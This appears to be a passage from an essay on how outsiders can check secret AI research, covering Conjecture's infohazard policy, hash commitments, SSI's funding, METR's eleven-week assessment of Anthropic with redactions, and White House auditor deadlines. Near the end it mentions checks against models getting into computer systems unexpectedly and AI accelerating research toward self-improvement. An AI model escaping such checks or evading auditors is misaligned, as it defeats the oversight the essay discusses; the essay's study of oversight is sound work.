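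Outsiders can examine most of what this money now pays for. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a channel of news and analysis about AI and linked to six new papers by the governance team, all accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. In November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign with a video about the danger of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), rcc complained that the video never defined superintelligence or explained why it might kill everyone. Another reader replied within hours that the video seemed fine, because plenty of people already distrusted AI companies and had heard the idea that AI could kill everyone.

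## 2022 to 2026: other ways of checking unpublished research

By 2026 MIRI had little new research left to withhold, but other organisations were still withholding theirs. Some of them gave outsiders assurances that MIRI's donors never had, such as written rules or an on-site reviewer.

### Conjecture's written rules

In its first year, Conjecture, an alignment company founded in London in 2022, published its rules for handling dangerous ideas. Its *Information Hazard Policy* explains how secrecy works in practice, including who decides that a project is secret and who can reverse that decision, whereas MIRI had mostly explained why it wanted secrecy. Yudkowsky, Christiano and several other researchers commented on the policy before Conjecture published it.

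Under the policy, every project was secret, private or public. Staff could discuss a secret project only with named individuals, and a private one only with certain groups. When a project began, its leader chose the level together with the "infohazard coordinator", Conjecture's chief executive Connor Leahy, who had access to every project. Anyone could ask for a new project to start as secret, and Leahy had to agree unless he could justify refusing. Each secret or private project had a document listing everybody who knew about it.

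Opening a project up was much harder. To make a secret project private, all its members and the coordinator had to agree. To make a private project public, all its members had to agree, consult trusted people outside Conjecture, and get the approval of a strong majority.

One reader pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a release, the chance that five members and the coordinator all agree is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%. With fifteen members and the coordinator, it is 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 19%. Conjecture, which was more worried about leaks, calculated that if each of thirty people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that nobody leaks is only 21%.

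Conjecture's rules were better than MIRI's in two respects. They applied only to ideas that might speed up the development of very capable AI, and explicitly not to things that would merely embarrass the company. An employee could not use them as an excuse for hiding a failed project to protect Conjecture's reputation. Staff could also say that they had a secret project, but nothing else about it. According to Jessica Taylor, people at MIRI weren't even supposed to ask what their colleagues were working on.

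But the rules gave outsiders almost no way to check the research. Conjecture consulted the trusted outsiders only when it wanted to publish something, so they could stop a dangerous release but had no chance to object if a harmless project stayed secret for three years. Nor did anyone ask them whether the secret work was any good. Conjecture preferred not to tell people how many secret projects existed unless they needed to know, which rules out the count of projects and outcomes that a critic later requested from MIRI. It also told staff to share secrets by word of mouth where possible, which makes leaks less likely but would leave a later reviewer with few written records.

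Another reader complained that the document described a procedure but, apart from five examples, didn't help anyone decide which ideas were dangerous. A third asked for a report in six months on how the rules were working, and noted that Conjecture might struggle to write one without leaking something. Outsiders could see that the rules looked sensible, but they had to trust Leahy and his colleagues to follow them and to notice if the secret projects were making no progress.

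### Does a whole field need one default?

Conjecture wanted a project to start out secret if it could conceivably lead to more capable AI. That would include much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because people who understand how a network works may also see how to improve it.

In one documented case, published research on how language models work helped another team design new ones. Early in 2022, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, described "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared and the model reads "Harry" again, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely to come next. Later that year, a team led from Stanford was looking for a faster alternative to the standard design for language models. It used small tests modelled on induction heads to find out what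 its own designs were missing. Soares had cited no such case in 2018, and this one took months, whereas he had allowed for five or ten years. But many safety researchers also used the work on induction heads, and could not have done so if Anthropic had kept it private.

In 2023 the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that there was no general answer to whether people should publish such work. They thought the decision should depend mainly on how much a finding helps alignment compared with how easily somebody could use it to make AI more capable. They recommended that researchers publish work widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and show it to a few trusted people and organisations first if it has a lot.

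This approach seems better than either default. Publishing everything makes no exception for cases like the Stanford one, while MIRI's rule also keeps private the results that nobody has reason to fear. This approach does require researchers to predict what other people will do with an idea, which MIRI thought it couldn't do. But a finding about a particular network is closer to practice than a new theory of optimization, so its likely uses may be easier to guess.

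Private circulation also lets some people besides the authors criticize a result. People outside the trusted list, such as donors and students nobody knows yet, benefit only indirectly, and people who survey the field miss the work entirely. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* drew on a year of papers, forum posts and tweets. It links to about 800 items, but its compilers used only public information and warned that this made their picture of the field inaccurate by an unknown amount.

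### How to date a result without revealing it

A group that wants to keep a result private can still prove later that it had the result on a certain date. Galileo did something like this in 1610, when he sent colleagues a scrambled Latin sentence saying that he had seen Saturn as three bodies. (He was looking at the rings through a poor telescope.) If somebody else had announced this first, he could have unscrambled the letters to show that he already knew. But an anagram can have more than one solution, so it doesn't tie its author to a single claim. Johannes Kepler rearranged Galileo's letters into a line of bad Latin about two moons of Mars.

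A cryptographic hash function works much better. It is a public procedure that turns any file into a short code. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, and the smallest change to the file gives a completely different code. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, or to recover a file from its code except by guessing.

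A research group could use it like this:

1. The researchers write up their result in a file.
2. They add a long random string to the end of the file and save it.
3. They compute the file's hash and publish it somewhere with a date that outsiders trust, such as a newspaper.
4. They keep the file private for as long as they like.
5. When they want to reveal the result, they publish the whole file, including the random string. Anyone can compute the hash and check that it matches the one in the newspaper.

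The random string matters when the text is easy to guess. Suppose the file contained only a rating on a scale from 1 to 5, in the sentence "We expect our progress next year to be a 3". A reader could hash all five versions and see which one matched. If the file also contains 256 random bits, the reader would have to try up to 2<sup>256</sup> versions of each sentence, which no computer could do.

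A match proves that somebody had exactly this text by the date of the newspaper. It doesn't prove that the group wrote the text, or that the text is true or important, since any text can be hashed. If the group never releases the file, outsiders can't learn anything about the research from its hash.

Somebody could also cheat by publishing a hash for every possible set of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible sets, and the cheater could later open only the hash for the set that turned out to be right. To prevent this, a group could promise to publish one hash every January and open it on a stated date. Readers would then notice a second hash, or one that was never opened.

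MIRI could have published a hash of a file listing its milestones for 2019, meaning the programs and theorems it expected from the new directions, and released the file when it reported the failure. If some milestones were still too dangerous to reveal, MIRI could have shown the file to one outside reader, who could have used the hash to check that nobody had changed it. A hash could strengthen insider review because researchers who expect a visitor have a strong incentive to revise their records.

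No alignment group appears to have done this for a body of withheld research, though it takes a few minutes and costs nothing. People usually date a result to claim credit for it. MIRI wasn't competing for credit, so a sealed forecast would mainly have created a record of its own mistakes.

In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof lets a writer convince a reader that the writer knows a valid proof of a theorem without revealing the proof. In principle, an alignment group could use one to show that a secret proof was correct. But it would have to publish the statement of the theorem, and for MIRI the right statement was often the insight it wanted to protect. The reader would still have to decide whether the theorem mattered.

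### Investors in a company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has received far more money for secret research than MIRI ever did. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It set out to build a safe superintelligence without releasing products along the way.

Three months after it started, SSI had ten employees and raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. These figures come from IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese report that also names Nvidia and Alphabet among the investors in the 2025 round. SSI's valuation had grown more than sixfold in seven months, though outsiders had seen no new research that could explain the increase.

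In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia made a further investment in SSI. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected to have ten times as much computing power within a year. The companies didn't disclose the amount, but press reports put it at $5 billion. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), cites the data company PitchBook for a total of $7 billion before this deal, about 400 times what MIRI spent from 2018 to 2020. SSI had no revenue, and 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

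Sutskever described the research only briefly in public. According to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, he said that SSI had research worth scaling up and that a large Nvidia computer would let it do so. This self-report is less detailed than those Soares wrote for MIRI's donors. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close.

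Investors can tolerate this much secrecy partly because they have rights that donors lack. They own shares, which they may be able to sell. In a young American company they typically also get votes, first claim on the proceeds if the company is sold, and a contractual right to see its accounts. SSI hasn't published its terms, so its investors may have more or less than this. Donors to a charity own no part of it. Unless they attached conditions to the gift, the right to sue the charity for misusing its money normally belongs to the state's attorney general, and research that honestly fails isn't misuse.

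A large investor can also demand to see the research before paying. Nvidia announced that it had made its deal with SSI after gaining deep access to the company's closely guarded work. This is a form of insider review, and it is better evidence than MIRI's large funders offered between 2019 and 2021, when none of them mentioned reading the withheld results. Nvidia could also lose billions if its experts were wrong. But it had other reasons to invest. It already owned a stake in SSI, and the deal moved SSI, which had mostly been using Google's chips, to Nvidia's. Nvidia may well get some of the money back through hardware sales to SSI.

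Investors can also value a company highly without expecting it to succeed. If SSI would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, a 3.2% chance of success would justify a price of $32 billion, ignoring the years investors would wait for a return. Investors who hold shares in many such companies can do well even if most of them fail.

Even a perfectly informed investor has a different question from MIRI's donors. Nvidia wanted to know whether SSI could build something valuable. Nvidia could profit greatly, at least for a while, from a powerful AI that nobody knew how to align. Outsiders who care about safety still have to trust Sutskever, as MIRI's donors had to trust Soares and Yudkowsky.

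### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had much better access to secret research than MIRI's reviewers ever did. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team worked at Anthropic to find out how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research. A week later, METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

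Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the company's side of the arrangement. Anthropic wanted to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. It would therefore let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. It said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they were assessing or depend on it financially.

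According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team's effort equaled that of about two and a half full-time staff. Over eleven weeks that comes to roughly 1,100 hours, compared with the 100 that Daniel Dewey spent on MIRI's agenda in 2016. METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

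METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

Based on everything it had seen, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, but called this guess very uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team was not unanimous about the main conclusion.

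In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had given a much higher figure, saying that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon and then wait a week for a computer to run it. The figure, like Soares's 2019 report that he felt less confused each week, described how the work felt, which is a poor guide to how fast the whole project is moving.

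### The evidence readers couldn't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. MIRI had given much the same reason in 2018, although Anthropic also had competitors to worry about. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

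METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It had seen estimates of algorithmic progress and details of research bottlenecks, for example, but couldn't describe them. This is better than silence because readers at least know which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, whereas MIRI's donors didn't know how many results there were.

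A reader of the report can conclude that a competent outside team with months of access thinks Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but not whether another team would have agreed. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. Readers can't test this alarming conclusion because Anthropic redacted the details they would need.

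People could still dispute the parts that remained. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputed the 80% figure using a model in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. Labour includes the work of AI, and computing power is what researchers use for experiments. If both double, labour multiplies progress by 2<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 1.46 and computing power multiplies it by 2<sup>0.45</sup> ≈ 1.37, so progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that doubling, and any new staff would reduce AI's share further. Tadepalli put AI's share below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is different from the computing power used for experiments.

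His objection began from Anthropic's incentive to buy more computing power as its researchers became faster. Somebody with METR's access could check how much the company had actually bought. Even colleagues of the METR team had no more access than the public. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, hadn't seen the unredacted report when she wrote *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

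### Would METR have said so if the news were bad?

Insider review is most useful when the reviewer is willing to embarrass the host, as METR had been. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

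METR also found a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, which METR read, Anthropic was less sure and considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July 2026 models was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public document could not have discovered this gap. The equivalent for MIRI would have been someone who could compare the December 2019 appeal with the researchers' own notes.

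METR's independence has limits. Two months before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a building with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. He also thought METR had too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

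The most serious criticism concerns METR's authority, and the assessment supports it. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could report this but couldn't do anything about it. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. During the project Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. In some cases MIRI's funders had closer ties to MIRI, and they seldom explained how they had handled them.

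Gyges's criticism of METR's independence is less convincing, because METR published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. An accountant who had never met anyone at the company would be more independent, but probably couldn't have understood the evidence. Open Philanthropy faced the same trade-off when it chose reviewers for MIRI's papers in 2016.

METR also had an easier question to answer than MIRI's donors did. It wanted to know how fast a company was progressing, and it had years of test scores to measure this with. No index measures the value of an alignment theory. If METR had spent eleven weeks at MIRI in 2019, it could have counted the working programs and proven theorems, but it would have had to judge for itself whether they would ever help align an AI, and the reviewers in 2016 had disagreed on that kind of judgment.

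### Auditors by 31 December

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor the safety of its models. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, lists their other promises. Each company will form an internal team and, by the end of December, announce a process for checking that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by then.

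These promises carry out a nonbinding accord that the companies signed in September, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House's terms, as Reuters reported them, don't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. They also don't specify how much an auditor may see, or whether a company can redact the findings or dismiss an auditor it dislikes. METR's experience suggests that these details matter more than the date of the contract. If an auditor reports only to the company, outsiders have to trust the auditor as they would any other insider. An auditor who can disclose that a company has withheld evidence or dropped a check gives them some information to judge by, even without the power to stop the company.

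The auditors will check whether models behave safely, and may never consider whether a company's alignment research is good. SSI isn't one of the six companies, but its investor Nvidia is.
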